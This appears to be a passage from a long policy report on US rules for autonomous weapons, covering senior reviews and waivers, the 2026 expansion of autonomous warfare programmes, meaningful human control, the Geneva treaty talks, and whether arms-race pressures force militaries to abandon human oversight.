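At the first review, the officials examine the weapon's design, the test plans and a preliminary legal opinion. They also have to verify that the design and planned use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. At the second review, they need test results, evidence that operators understand the weapon's limits, and a full legal review. They must also confirm that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

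Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from these reviews, as are autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment. The most important exemption covers weapons that defend a base or a crewed vehicle against attacks too sudden or too numerous for people to handle. An operator must supervise these weapons, and they may target only equipment, not people.

Materiel includes aircraft with people in them, so Patriot appears to fit the exemption when it defends a base, although two of its errors in 2003 killed three airmen. An exempt weapon must still go through testing and legal review. The Pentagon could argue that senior officials should spend their time on unfamiliar weapons, but Patriot was already familiar when it made those errors.

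The 2023 revision widened the exemption. Previously, operators had to be in the same place as the defensive weapon, where they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Now they can supervise it over a network. Scharre gives the example of Aegis, the Navy's air and missile defense system, which the Pentagon could now put on an uncrewed ship without special approval. The operators would then depend on a communications link to stop it, and an enemy could jam the link.

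The deputy secretary of defense can also waive both reviews "in cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define urgent need or specify when a waiver expires. LawAI lists an "Autonomous Weapons Waiver Policy" among the notable provisions of the defense policy act for fiscal 2026.

It is unclear from public information whether the senior review has ever stopped a weapon, or how well it works. Breaking Defense (2023) reports that in 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet been required to go through it. According to the article, either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or any that did had received a waiver. Developers might also have kept an operator in charge of choosing targets to avoid the review, in which case it worked as a deterrent. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, reports that it asked again in January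 2023 and that an official said he could not comment on individual systems.

### When a DARPA prototype comes under review

The directive binds all the Pentagon's agencies, so DARPA's managers are supposed to plan for human judgment, testing and safety from the design stage. But the first senior review comes only before "formal development", and DARPA has usually handed a project over by then. In the largest programs, formal development begins at a decision point called Milestone B. In others, it begins after a preliminary design review, once engineers have matured the technology and reduced its main risks.

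Suppose DARPA builds six drones that hunt for radar trucks, arms them and lets them choose their own targets on a desert range. This needs no senior approval because it is an experiment. If the Air Force then wants to develop the design, three officials must review and approve it before development starts, and three must do so before the drones reach a squadron. If a war breaks out and a commander asks for the six prototypes, they may never have had the first review. They would still need the second, because the directive counts putting a prototype into operational use as fielding. They could skip it only if the deputy secretary signed a waiver.

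There are good reasons to review a weapon this late. Most DARPA projects fail, so reviewing every one would take up senior officials' time with weapons that will never exist. A test range is also the right place to discover that a drone attacks the wrong trucks. But by the time anyone outside DARPA has to approve the weapon, there is a working prototype, a contractor who wants to build it and often a service that wants to buy it, which makes refusing harder than it would have been three years earlier.

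Pentagon leaders have rejected a weapon late in its development at least once. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon developed LOCAAS, a small weapon that could fly up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles for mobile missile launchers and destroy whatever matched its library of targets. According to CNAS, LOCAAS passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought it too likely to attack the wrong thing, especially on longer flights over larger areas. A data link would have let an operator check the target, but it would have cost more and given the enemy something to attack. The leaders made this decision when no enemy was fielding large numbers of similar weapons against American forces.

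### The expansion of 2026

The Pentagon now plans to buy many more autonomous weapons. Its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group develops and fields large numbers of drones and other uncrewed systems. At a Senate hearing on May 19, 2026, Senator Joni Ernst said the Pentagon's budget request would raise the group's funding from $225 million in fiscal 2026 to $55 billion in fiscal 2027, more than 240 times as much, according to The Cipher Brief. She added that the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate".

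Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, replied that the directive "absolutely needs updating". He cited what adversaries could do and what the Pentagon had learned in Iran. The Pentagon wanted autonomous systems to find mines in the Strait of Hormuz, and interceptors in space that could hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before the missile released decoys. He said that different autonomous weapons carry different risks, and that he expected the policy to change more often than it had before.

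Having only ninety seconds to act is a good reason not to require a person to approve each interception, but a weaker reason to change the senior review, which takes place months or years before anyone fires. The budget is also a poor guide to how many reviews the Pentagon will need, because spending the whole $55 billion on copies of one approved drone would require no new approvals.

Frequent changes to weapons would strain the review system further. A weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures come to differ substantially from what the officials approved. Suppose the Pentagon had 40 types of autonomous weapon and substantially changed each one four times a year. With two reviews per change, the officials would face 320 decisions a year, more than one every working day. They could keep up by delegating decisions, reading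 less carefully, or deciding that most changes were not substantial. They could also approve a range of changes in advance, which would preserve more control if testers checked that each update stayed within that range.

Michael did not say whether he wanted stricter or looser rules, and an update could contain both. The Office of Senator Coons (2026) published a draft bill that would write into law the duty to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" and require personnel to monitor deployed AI weapons consistently. The phrase would still be vague, but the Pentagon could no longer remove it without Congress.

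There is no clear sign that a revised directive has appeared. Tan was still asking for updated definitions two months after the hearing, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) mentions no new version in December. The omission is weak evidence, because an article about a new command might not mention the directive. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress's defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so they should know before the public does.

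The Pentagon is changing who builds and buys these weapons. Project Agincourt, which Hegseth created in September to prepare the Autonomous Warfare Command, is already at work. National Law Review describes a small office that will recommend where the services should invest and will try out a new way of buying weapons that emphasizes rapid testing and fielding. Most of the money will stay with the services. The Army aims to field autonomous combat vehicles, artillery and other systems by fiscal 2028.

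According to a November 30 memo that Vincent obtained, the command's mission now has official approval. The project's leaders want to send the president a nominee for commander by January 7, 2027, and to have the command in initial operation by October 1, 2027. They plan to discuss the command's legal powers with Congress by the end of December. They write that the secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not pass the legislation they want.

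Sources disagree about how much Congress can prevent. Vincent reports that a new command of this kind must be authorized by law. National Law Review says that the president can create the command under existing law if he notifies Congress, but that special powers over budgets and purchasing may need legislation. Either way, the Senate would have to confirm a four-star commander, so it would have one chance to refuse.

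The new command could also complicate the directive. The heads of the services, the commander of special operations and the directors of agencies such as DARPA must submit weapons for senior review. The commander of autonomous warfare is not on the list, because the post did not exist in 2023. The directive still binds every part of the Pentagon, including the new command, but somebody would have to decide who submits the command's weapons. A Senate proposal for a similar command would also give it authority over operational testing, so the organization under pressure to field drones quickly would be responsible for finding out whether they work.

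Michael's position has become more powerful too. His office oversees DARPA, and he is one of the three officials who approve a weapon before formal development. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a review dated October 14, 2026, notes that in August 2025 the Pentagon also put him in charge of its chief AI office, which had previously reported to the deputy secretary. That office advises on AI in autonomous weapons and on how to test it. He now supervises much of the research and some of the people who check it, and he gives one of the three approvals. The other two officials do not report to him.

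### The review of ten AI projects

GAO examined how well the Pentagon follows its own principles for "responsible AI", which apply to far more than weapons. A 2021 memo set out six tenets on matters such as oversight, testing and staff training, and the Pentagon then drew up 64 tasks to put them into practice. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR news story, quotes Alissa Czyz, who directed the review. She said people at the Pentagon understood that the tenets were important, but that the tenets came from a memo, not a department instruction.

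GAO surveyed ten officials, each from a different part of the Pentagon, about one AI project each. The projects included software that identifies targets, processes surveillance or helps commanders make tactical decisions. According to KJZZ, six of the officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in real operations. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's responsible AI tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Most had taken at least the first steps to apply the tenets, as ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* also reports.

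Teams are supposed to look for risks, so the six that found them are not necessarily the ones to worry about. The other four projects may be safer or may have had less scrutiny. Four projects had requirements that did not match the tenets, which is more troubling because developers build to the requirements. Some of the ten projects were at an early stage, however, so there may be time to change them.

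The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026, and GAO's ten projects are weak evidence about the rest. If six projects in a random sample of ten had known risks, the true share could be anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent, with 95 percent confidence. GAO did not choose its ten at random, so even that wide range does not apply. The survey also relied on officials' accounts of their own projects and did not measure how often the systems fail. It does establish that some AI projects have gone ahead with requirements that don't match the Pentagon's principles.

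GAO's findings about the overseers are firmer because they do not depend on the sample. The Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026, and officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during the reorganization that followed the office's move. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) adds that 29 of the 64 tasks were unfinished in April. A council where different parts of the Pentagon discuss such problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Four of those parts told GAO that more collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during that time.

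Even a fully staffed division could not by itself stop a bad weapon, because it has no veto. But before a weapon with AI enters formal development, the three senior officials must verify that there are plans to make it consistent with the responsible-AI program. They can still reject the weapon, but they have less to base that decision on because almost half of the program's tasks were incomplete.

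The Pentagon agreed to address the shortage of staff and give the council a charter, but GAO told NPR that it had done neither by October 22. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 puts speed first, and Hegseth said that month that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". GAO argues that responsible practices also speed up adoption, because soldiers are more willing to use systems they have reason to trust.

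### Meaningful human control

Critics of the directive often want it to require meaningful human control instead of an appropriate level of judgment. DiNapoli (2026), an Army lawyer, argues for this in *The End of the Loop*. He thinks the Pentagon should stop asking whether a person is in or on the loop, because the answer depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the task is driving the car, but only on the loop if the task is keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. The distinction also leaves out how much the person has to understand and the decisions people made earlier, such as how to train the software.

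In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a more precise account of meaningful human control, proposing two conditions. The first, tracking, requires a system's behavior to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. The second, tracing, requires that the system's behavior can be traced to at least one person who understands its abilities and possible effects and recognizes that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does.

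Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy rocket launchers in a valley within the next 40 minutes. Surveillance that morning showed no civilians there. The drone's software recognizes launchers well but doesn't check what is near them. After 20 minutes, a launcher stops beside a bus full of people fleeing the fighting. The drone destroys the launcher and kills nine people on the bus.

The attack fails the tracking condition because the drone would have attacked whether or not the bus was there, whereas the commander would have held fire if she had known about it.

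Whether the attack meets the tracing condition depends on what people knew. If the commander's training had taught her that the drone ignores bystanders, and she judged that the valley was empty enough, she can be held responsible for the deaths, even if her judgment was poor. But if she knew only that the drone recognizes launchers 98 percent of the time, and the engineers who knew that it ignores bystanders had never heard of the valley, the condition fails, because nobody understood both the weapon and the situation. The army could still punish her, but it would not have had meaningful control over the attack.

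The two failures need different remedies. Better training would help with tracing but would not have saved the people on the bus. Software that holds fire when other vehicles are close would help with tracking, as long as it recognized the bus. Giving an operator a live picture and a veto would help only if he could see the bus in time.

A weapon with no human in the loop can come close to meeting both conditions. CNAS describes CAPTOR, an American mine from 1979 that sat on the deep seabed and released a torpedo when its sonar detected a hostile submarine. It ignored ships on the surface, there were no civilian submarines to hit, and allied crews knew where the mines were. The people who placed it could predict fairly well what it would attack.

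DiNapoli believes that the Pentagon already applies a form of meaningful human control without calling it that. The directive partly supports him, since it requires developers to account for risks to bystanders and to train operators in a weapon's limits. The philosophers' conditions are also matters of degree and don't specify how much tracking is enough. Designers, commanders and lawmakers may have conflicting reasons for the system to track. Still, investigators could find out whether the drone's software accounted for nearby vehicles and what the commander knew more easily than they could determine whether her level of judgment was "appropriate".

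### The Geneva negotiations

The directive binds only the United States, and Human Rights Watch complains that the directive does nothing to curb the spread of autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed international rules in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons considered excessively harmful or indiscriminate. The talks work by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. In 2019 the governments agreed that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use force, but they did not agree on what that requires.

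In November 2026, a conference of the treaty's members gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The experts will also recommend its legal force and may propose a binding protocol. Anews reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", though the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty immediately.

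The Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot predict and on those that target people directly, and limits on other autonomous weapons. This would go further than the American directive, which requires senior approval for weapons that select human targets but does not forbid them. Supporters of a treaty argue that a machine should not decide to kill a person, and that when a machine kills the wrong person, it may be unclear who is responsible. The Red Cross said that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations at the UN General Assembly the month before.

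The United States and Russia have long resisted a binding treaty, and both voted against the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on the subject. They argue that the law of war already requires attackers, whatever weapon they use, to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid excessive harm to civilians and take precautions. Supporters of a treaty reply that these rules don't specify how much control a person must have. In the case of the bus, lawyers could argue over whether surveillance from that morning was a sufficient precaution.

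Opponents also argue that autonomy can save civilians, so a ban could lead to more deaths. CNAS supports the first claim with an analysis of the war in Afghanistan, which found that mistaken identification caused about half of the civilian casualties for which US forces were responsible. People made most of those mistakes. This shows that human judgment is poor in some situations, but it doesn't show that software would have done better. A ban on weapons that target people would also allow armed forces to use AI to warn a soldier that he may be aiming at a civilian.

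Governments have not agreed on a definition, which has slowed the talks and led some to consider a treaty premature. The Pentagon has worked with its own definition since 2012, which weakens that objection.

Verification is a more serious problem. A drone that waits for an operator's approval today could attack without it after a software update, and an inspector examining it from outside would see no difference. A treaty on autonomous weapons might have to rely on records of who approved each attack, which governments rarely share. A binding protocol would also apply only to the countries that accept it. The members of the same convention banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them widely, but most armies were not eager to have them.

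The experts have until late 2028 to produce a text. The Pentagon wants the Autonomous Warfare Command in operation about a year before that.

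## Whether competition forces militaries to give up control

Governments will accept limits on autonomous weapons only if they think they can afford them. In the Time extract, Jacobsen asked whether artificial intelligence, if it is possible, is therefore inevitable. People who answer yes for weapons usually point to competition. Their argument has four steps:

1. Rivals will build autonomous weapons whatever any one country decides.
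2. In war, the faster side wins.
3. Human oversight costs speed.
4. So whoever keeps human oversight loses.

If all four are true, armed forces will give up the ability to stop or redirect their weapons, even if nobody wants that.

### Who makes the argument

The physicist Steve Omohundro, whom Jacobsen quoted on the arms race, had set out most of this before her book appeared. Omohundro (2013) wrote in *Autonomous systems are imminent* that keeping a human in the loop limits a system's new actions to human speed, a great disadvantage when seconds matter. His first example was stock trading, where firms compete over milliseconds. He thought the pressure was strongest in war, especially in missile defense and cyberattacks, and he expected very powerful autonomous systems within about a decade.

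Robert Work, the former deputy secretary of defense, made the same point to the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organization, in 2019. In a war at machine speed, he asked, "at what point is the human an impediment?" He answered that nobody can keep up, so people have to delegate to machines. Will Roper, who then directed the Air Force's weapons buying, thought that the first country to build AI into its arsenal might have "an advantage forever".

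Some officers want to remove humans from the decision to kill. *Letting Go of the Loop* (Heins, 2018), written by an Air Force major at the Naval War College, begins with an 1893 battle in southern Africa. British colonial police with five machine guns killed about 2,000 Matabele fighters and lost five men, by a newspaper's count at the time. Heins fears that the United States could be on the losing side of the next such battle. He expects an otherwise weaker enemy to automate killing to act faster than Americans can react, and he thinks the United States would then have to do the same or risk defeat.

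In August 2020, DARPA tested the idea by sending several dozen drones and small ground vehicles to hunt for mock enemies among buildings near Seattle. There were too many machines for one operator to follow. Timothy Chung, who managed the program, said that when attacks came from several directions, people could not react quickly enough and "the systems can do better from not having someone intervene".

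In his January 2026 AI strategy for the Department of War, Pete Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". He mostly meant the speed at which the Pentagon adopts AI. He wanted soldiers to have new commercial models within 30 days of their public release.

Work and Chung were talking about speed in battle. Speed in fielding weapons needs separate evidence, because an army could field drones faster than its enemy and still have people approve the drones' attacks.

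### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled technology races as a simple mathematical game. They were mainly considering teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, but they think the model also fits other races in which coming first brings a large advantage.

Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so every precaution slows it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its project then succeeds with probability *s* or causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so the winner's safety level sets the risk for everyone.

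A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" toward the rival. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose Team A has a capability of 0.6 and Team B 0.5, both teams know these figures, and enmity is 1. If A had no competitor, it would choose complete safety. With B in the race, suppose A chooses a safety level of 0.5, for a score of 0.1. B can then win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4, so A has to cut further, and so on. The cuts end only when A's safety level reaches 0.1. A then scores 0.5, which is the most B can score even with no precautions, and the model gives ties to the more capable team. A wins the race, and the chance of disaster is 90 percent.

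When both capabilities are public, the general rule is:

winner's safety = gap in capability ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

If enmity falls to 0.5, A can keep a safety level of 0.2. At an enmity of 0.1, A can take every precaution, because B would gain nothing by taking risks to overtake it.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. By their formulas, if each team's capability could have been anything from 0 to 1 with equal likelihood, the same two teams at an enmity of 1 would get these results:

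| What the teams know | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0.5 | 50 percent |
| Only their own capability | 0.3 | 70 percent |
| Both capabilities | 0.1 | 90 percent |

Full knowledge looks especially bad here because the two teams are nearly equal. If B's capability were only 0.05, A would know it was far ahead and would keep its safety at 0.55. Averaged over all possible pairs of teams, the chance of disaster is 50 percent when neither team knows anything and about 67 percent in either of the other cases.

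The alarming figures depend heavily on how bad the teams think it would be to lose. An enmity of 1 means a government considers its rival's success as bad as a catastrophe. If it considered a catastrophe ten times as bad as losing, its enmity would be 0.1, and the danger in the example would disappear.

The game is also winner-take-all, and nobody can inspect a rival or enforce a rule. Real military competition usually lasts decades, and the side that comes second can copy the first or find a defense. Armstrong and colleagues accept that agreements could let teams escape the race, and suggest building trust between nations or merging projects.

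Another assumption is that safety never helps a team win. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong forum discussion, objected that systems need some kinds of safety to be effective at all. This objection applies especially to weapons, since a drone that attacks its own side is both unsafe and ineffective. But some precautions protect only bystanders, and a team in a hurry could still drop them.

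### How well governments know their rivals

The claim that rivals will build the technology is partly self-fulfilling. After Work launched a Pentagon push for new military technology in 2014, the Center for Public Integrity reports, other countries noticed and decided they needed their own innovations. In 2016, China unveiled a military research agency modeled on DARPA. Defense One (2015) had warned that if the United States merely gained the ability to fight with swarms of cheap robots, its competitors would want that ability too, though it conceded that they already wanted it. IEEE Spectrum's opinion article *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?* similarly argues that even an exaggerated belief that no nation can leave its enemies a monopoly on these weapons could drive an arms race.

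Governments have also raced to catch up with rivals who were actually behind them. In 1958, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles within three or four years. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing this "missile gap". By September 1961, after spy satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, the estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the United States was ahead. It still went on to deploy 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union built up its own force, and by about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

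Such a mistake would be dangerous in the race model. If Team A wrongly believed that Team B's capability was 0.59 instead of 0.5, the rule would lead Team A to cut its safety to 0.01.

Intelligence agencies also underestimate rivals. When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had been predicting mid-1953 as the most likely date. A planner therefore can't discount every warning about a rival. But a government that prepares for the worst can give its rival a reason to do what the government feared.

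### Where speed matters

Speed matters most when a weapon defends against other fast weapons. In 2021, General Mike Murray, who led the Army's modernization command, described a hypothetical attack by a hundred low-flying drones that jam American sensors. Breaking Defense's *Artificial Intelligence, Lawyers And Laws Of War* (2021) reports that he doubted a person could make a hundred separate decisions in time, or would need to when no one was aboard the targets. For decades, the Navy has relied on the Phalanx gun, which finds, tracks and fires at incoming missiles by itself.

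Murray did not extend the argument to every attack. Inside Defense quotes him as expecting "nuanced cases" in which people cannot keep up, and he told the same audience that a person must take part in any decision to use lethal force against another person. This requirement is stricter than the Pentagon's directive, which doesn't require a person to approve such attacks, though Murray believed it was well within current policy.

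In other situations, acting quickly would be a disaster. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Fujimoto and Benz recount how the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, distrusted the system and reported the warning as a false alarm instead of following procedure. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missiles. A faster system that passed the warning straight to the launch crews would have been worse for the Soviet Union as well as for everyone else.

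Speed is also of little use without accuracy. The Center for Public Integrity describes an experiment in Singapore in which a computer network went through 1.2 million images in 90 seconds but identified the objects correctly only 58 percent of the time. A weapon that made mistakes at that rate would hurt even a military that cared nothing about civilians, because it would waste ammunition and reveal its position.

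Omohundro's example of stock trading supports his argument less than it seems to. In May 2010, automated trading helped drive American share prices down by almost a tenth within minutes before they recovered. In 2012, faulty software lost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in 45 minutes. After the 2010 crash, regulators introduced automatic pauses when a share's price moves too fast. Trading firms survived being slowed down because the pauses applied to all their competitors too. No regulator can impose such limits on armies, although a treaty might partly do so.

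### What oversight costs

AI can make an attack much faster while a person still approves it. In a 2020 Army exercise, software found possible targets in satellite images and sent them to artillery batteries in tens of seconds, instead of the usual tens of minutes. Murray emphasized that a person approved every order before it reached the guns.

Suppose the old process took 20 minutes and the new one takes 40 seconds, including 10 seconds for a person to look at the target and approve it. The software has saved more than 19 minutes, and removing the person would save only 10 more seconds. Those seconds hardly matter if the target is a parked truck. Without the person, the process would still take 30 seconds, which is too slow to stop a missile that will arrive in 15, so only a fully automatic defense would work.

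Designers can also reduce the delay by changing what the person decides. At 5 seconds per drone, an operator would need more than eight minutes to approve attacks on a hundred incoming drones one by one, but might need only 5 seconds to approve one attack on the whole swarm. Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the Pentagon's 2012 policy, has asked whether someone who decides to engage a swarm must pick out every drone. But an operator who gave a single approval would not catch a friendly aircraft that had strayed into the swarm.

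The Seattle exercise is weaker evidence against oversight than Chung's remark suggests. The robots carried radio transmitters instead of weapons, and beacons represented the enemy fighters, so a robot didn't have to tell a fighter from a resident. Chung's program was based on the assumption that AI would eventually identify enemies reliably enough to trust. The exercise could show that a swarm coordinates its movements better without interruptions, but not that it would choose the right people to attack.

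DARPA is still working on this kind of coordination. Defense One (2026) reports that DARPA's DICE program aims to let machines form their own teams to carry out complex missions. People could supervise such a team by setting its task and limits, but they would struggle to follow how the machines divided the work.

### Commanders who distrust the weapon

Many officers don't want weapons that they can't predict. The Center for Public Integrity found deep skepticism among them about giving robots the authority to kill. It also reports that Britain has rarely let its Brimstone missiles use their full autonomy. Robert Work said he knew of nobody in the military who was trying to remove people entirely from lethal decisions. Robert Brizzolara, who managed the Navy's uncrewed ship Sea Hunter, expected to need a body of test evidence to win over commanders. After exercises with armed robots, cadets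 at West Point, the Army's academy, were unsure how much authority to give the machines, according to a second Center for Public Integrity article.

This caution is partly self-interest. In October 1944, the American submarine USS *Tang* fired a torpedo that circled back and sank it, killing 78 of the 87 men aboard. After Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, the Air Force didn't need a treaty to persuade it to restrict them. Oversight can prevent losses as well as cause them, so it puts a side at a disadvantage only when the delay does more harm than the prevented mistakes would have done.

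Heins agrees that commanders are "right to be wary", because they answer for everything their forces do, but he argues that they would keep control in another form. Officers already give human subordinates an objective and limits and let them decide how to proceed, and he thinks they could treat machines the same way. But a lieutenant who finds a hospital where the map shows a barracks will usually understand that the order no longer makes sense. A commander can expect that of a machine only if its designers foresaw the problem or its training happened to cover it.

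A military's self-interest also does not reliably protect other people. An army has good reason to reject a drone that attacks its own soldiers but less reason to reject one that mistakes foreign civilians for soldiers. A government that expects to lose a war may accept dangers to its own side as well. And commanders can trust a machine too much, as the Patriot crews did.

Pentagon leaders are now pushing against the officers' caution. Hegseth's strategy tells officials to measure how quickly they deploy AI, and exercises that make no meaningful use of AI and autonomy face a budget review. It also creates a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law. The directive on autonomous weapons is Pentagon policy, not law, and the strategy doesn't specify whether the board could waive any part of it. An officer who wants six more months of testing would have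 to argue for it to superiors who have written that delay is the greater risk.

### Nixon's renunciation and the Soviet program

Biological weapons are a test case for whether a country can stop while its rival continues. On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced them and committed the United States to destroying its stocks and limiting its research to defense, without waiting for any other country to promise the same. The United States had destroyed its stocks by 1973.

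When Nixon renounced biological weapons, he gave up little that his generals needed. These weapons act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the army that uses them, and American nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. Some of his advisers also saw that a cheap way to kill large numbers of people would mainly help countries too poor to build nuclear weapons. The physicist Max Tegmark makes a similar case for banning autonomous weapons, arguing that the United States would be less secure if every terrorist could afford them.

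Nixon's decision helped lead to the Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and soon afterward greatly expanded its biological weapons program. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian pharmaceutical organization, and the whole program eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, but in 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had been responsible.

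The convention had no inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Inspectors with a right to visit Sverdlovsk would probably have exposed the program much sooner. An American-led team of scientists investigated in the early 1990s and found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on the day of the leak, a pattern that contaminated meat couldn't explain.

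Routine inspections might have achieved less, because a factory can use the same tanks to grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon. After a senior scientist defected from Biopreparat in 1989, British and American experts visited several of its laboratories. They saw suspicious equipment, but their hosts denied everything. Fujimoto and Benz write that governments have not agreed on formal verification because many governments and companies are involved, research skills have spread around the world, and most of the technology has peaceful uses.

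They expect military AI to be harder still. Inspectors for a nuclear missile treaty could distinguish two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside by measuring the neutrons from their warheads, but software has nothing comparable for inspectors to measure.

Better verification might also have given the United States a reason to restart its program, though the United States did not resume production even after its officials publicly accused the Soviet Union of violations in the 1980s. It held back despite Soviet cheating because it had never depended on the weapon. This is a counterexample to the claim that whoever abstains loses, though the two countries never fought a war that would have tested that claim. Restraint would be harder with a weapon that armies expect to use every day and that might decide battles.

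### What a country loses by abstaining

People who oppose abstaining can also appeal to the concern about control. A government that refuses to develop a weapon doesn't stop others from developing it, and may then have less control over what the weapon does to its people.

If a country avoided a military technology, its engineers would know less about how the weapon behaves and fails, which is part of the reasoning behind DARPA's mission to create surprises before others do. They would also be slower to build defenses. Heins describes a January 2018 attack by 13 explosive-carrying drones on two Russian bases in Syria. Russia stopped the attack, but three of the drones still exploded when they hit the ground. At the same rate, an attack with 1,300 drones would cause 300 explosions. Soldiers would need a highly automated defense against so many drones, and a country that had avoided the technology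 might not have one.

If a country did not build a weapon, other governments would decide who gets it and on what terms, as China did when it sold armed drones to countries the United States had turned down. A country without the weapon also has less to offer in negotiations. In 1983, NATO began placing new medium-range missiles in Europe to counter Soviet ones. Four years later, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate the whole class. Supporters of arming first see this as proof that the Soviet Union gave up its missiles because the West had some to trade, although the years in between were among the more dangerous of the Cold War. In 2021, a commission Congress created to study AI and national security advised the United States to resist calls for a ban on autonomous weapons.

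These are good reasons to learn about a weapon, but a country can do that without fielding it. The United States continued defensive research on germs after 1969, and Heins himself recommends starting with defensive uses of autonomy. But defensive research can look much like preparation for attack. In the late 1990s, the CIA built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet to learn how it worked, and critics argued that the convention forbade this. Similarly, an automated gun that shoots down drones could need only new software to fire at people.

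The argument against abstaining also does not show that a country must give up human control of its weapons. A government could build a drone swarm, learn its weaknesses, develop defenses against it and still require an officer to approve each attack on people. It would lose some speed but keep most of the benefits that opponents of abstaining have in mind.

### Wanting adversaries to keep people in command

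Countries that fear their rivals will remove human oversight first could each insist that the others keep humans in control of their military systems. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that this might be the best arms control. They think a machine that pursued military goals without human compassion would be more dangerous than an enemy's officers. They admit that the proposal is counterintuitive, since a country normally wants its enemy's weapons to be slow and unreliable and has no reason to trust the enemy's officers.

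Accidents give adversaries another shared reason to keep control. If an autonomous weapon sinks a foreign ship by mistake, the weapon's owner may be unable to explain what went wrong or assure others that it won't happen again. Fujimoto and Benz warn that governments would find such a crisis very hard to calm.

The race model shows both the appeal of this proposal and its weakness. With the same two teams, whose capabilities are 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, and an enmity of 0.5, A wins without an agreement at a safety level of 0.2. The payoffs are 0.2 for A and 0.1 for B. If both promise complete safety and keep the promise, A still wins, but the payoffs rise to 1 for A and 0.5 for B. However, if B secretly cut its safety to just under 0.9, it would win the race and receive almost 0.9 instead of 0.5. Both teams would want the agreement, but A would be unwise to rely on it unless it could detect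 such a cut.

In November 2024, President Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement doesn't provide for inspections, but each country has a strong reason to honor it, because a mistaken launch could lead to its own destruction. But a commander who lets a drone operate without human control takes a much smaller risk and may gain an immediate advantage.

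Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that nobody can yet verify whether an advanced AI model would make decisions that escalate a war. They propose research on tamper-resistant ways to monitor the computing power that countries use for military AI. Such monitoring could reveal a large effort to train new models, but a country could remove the step in which a person approves an attack with hardly any extra computing power.
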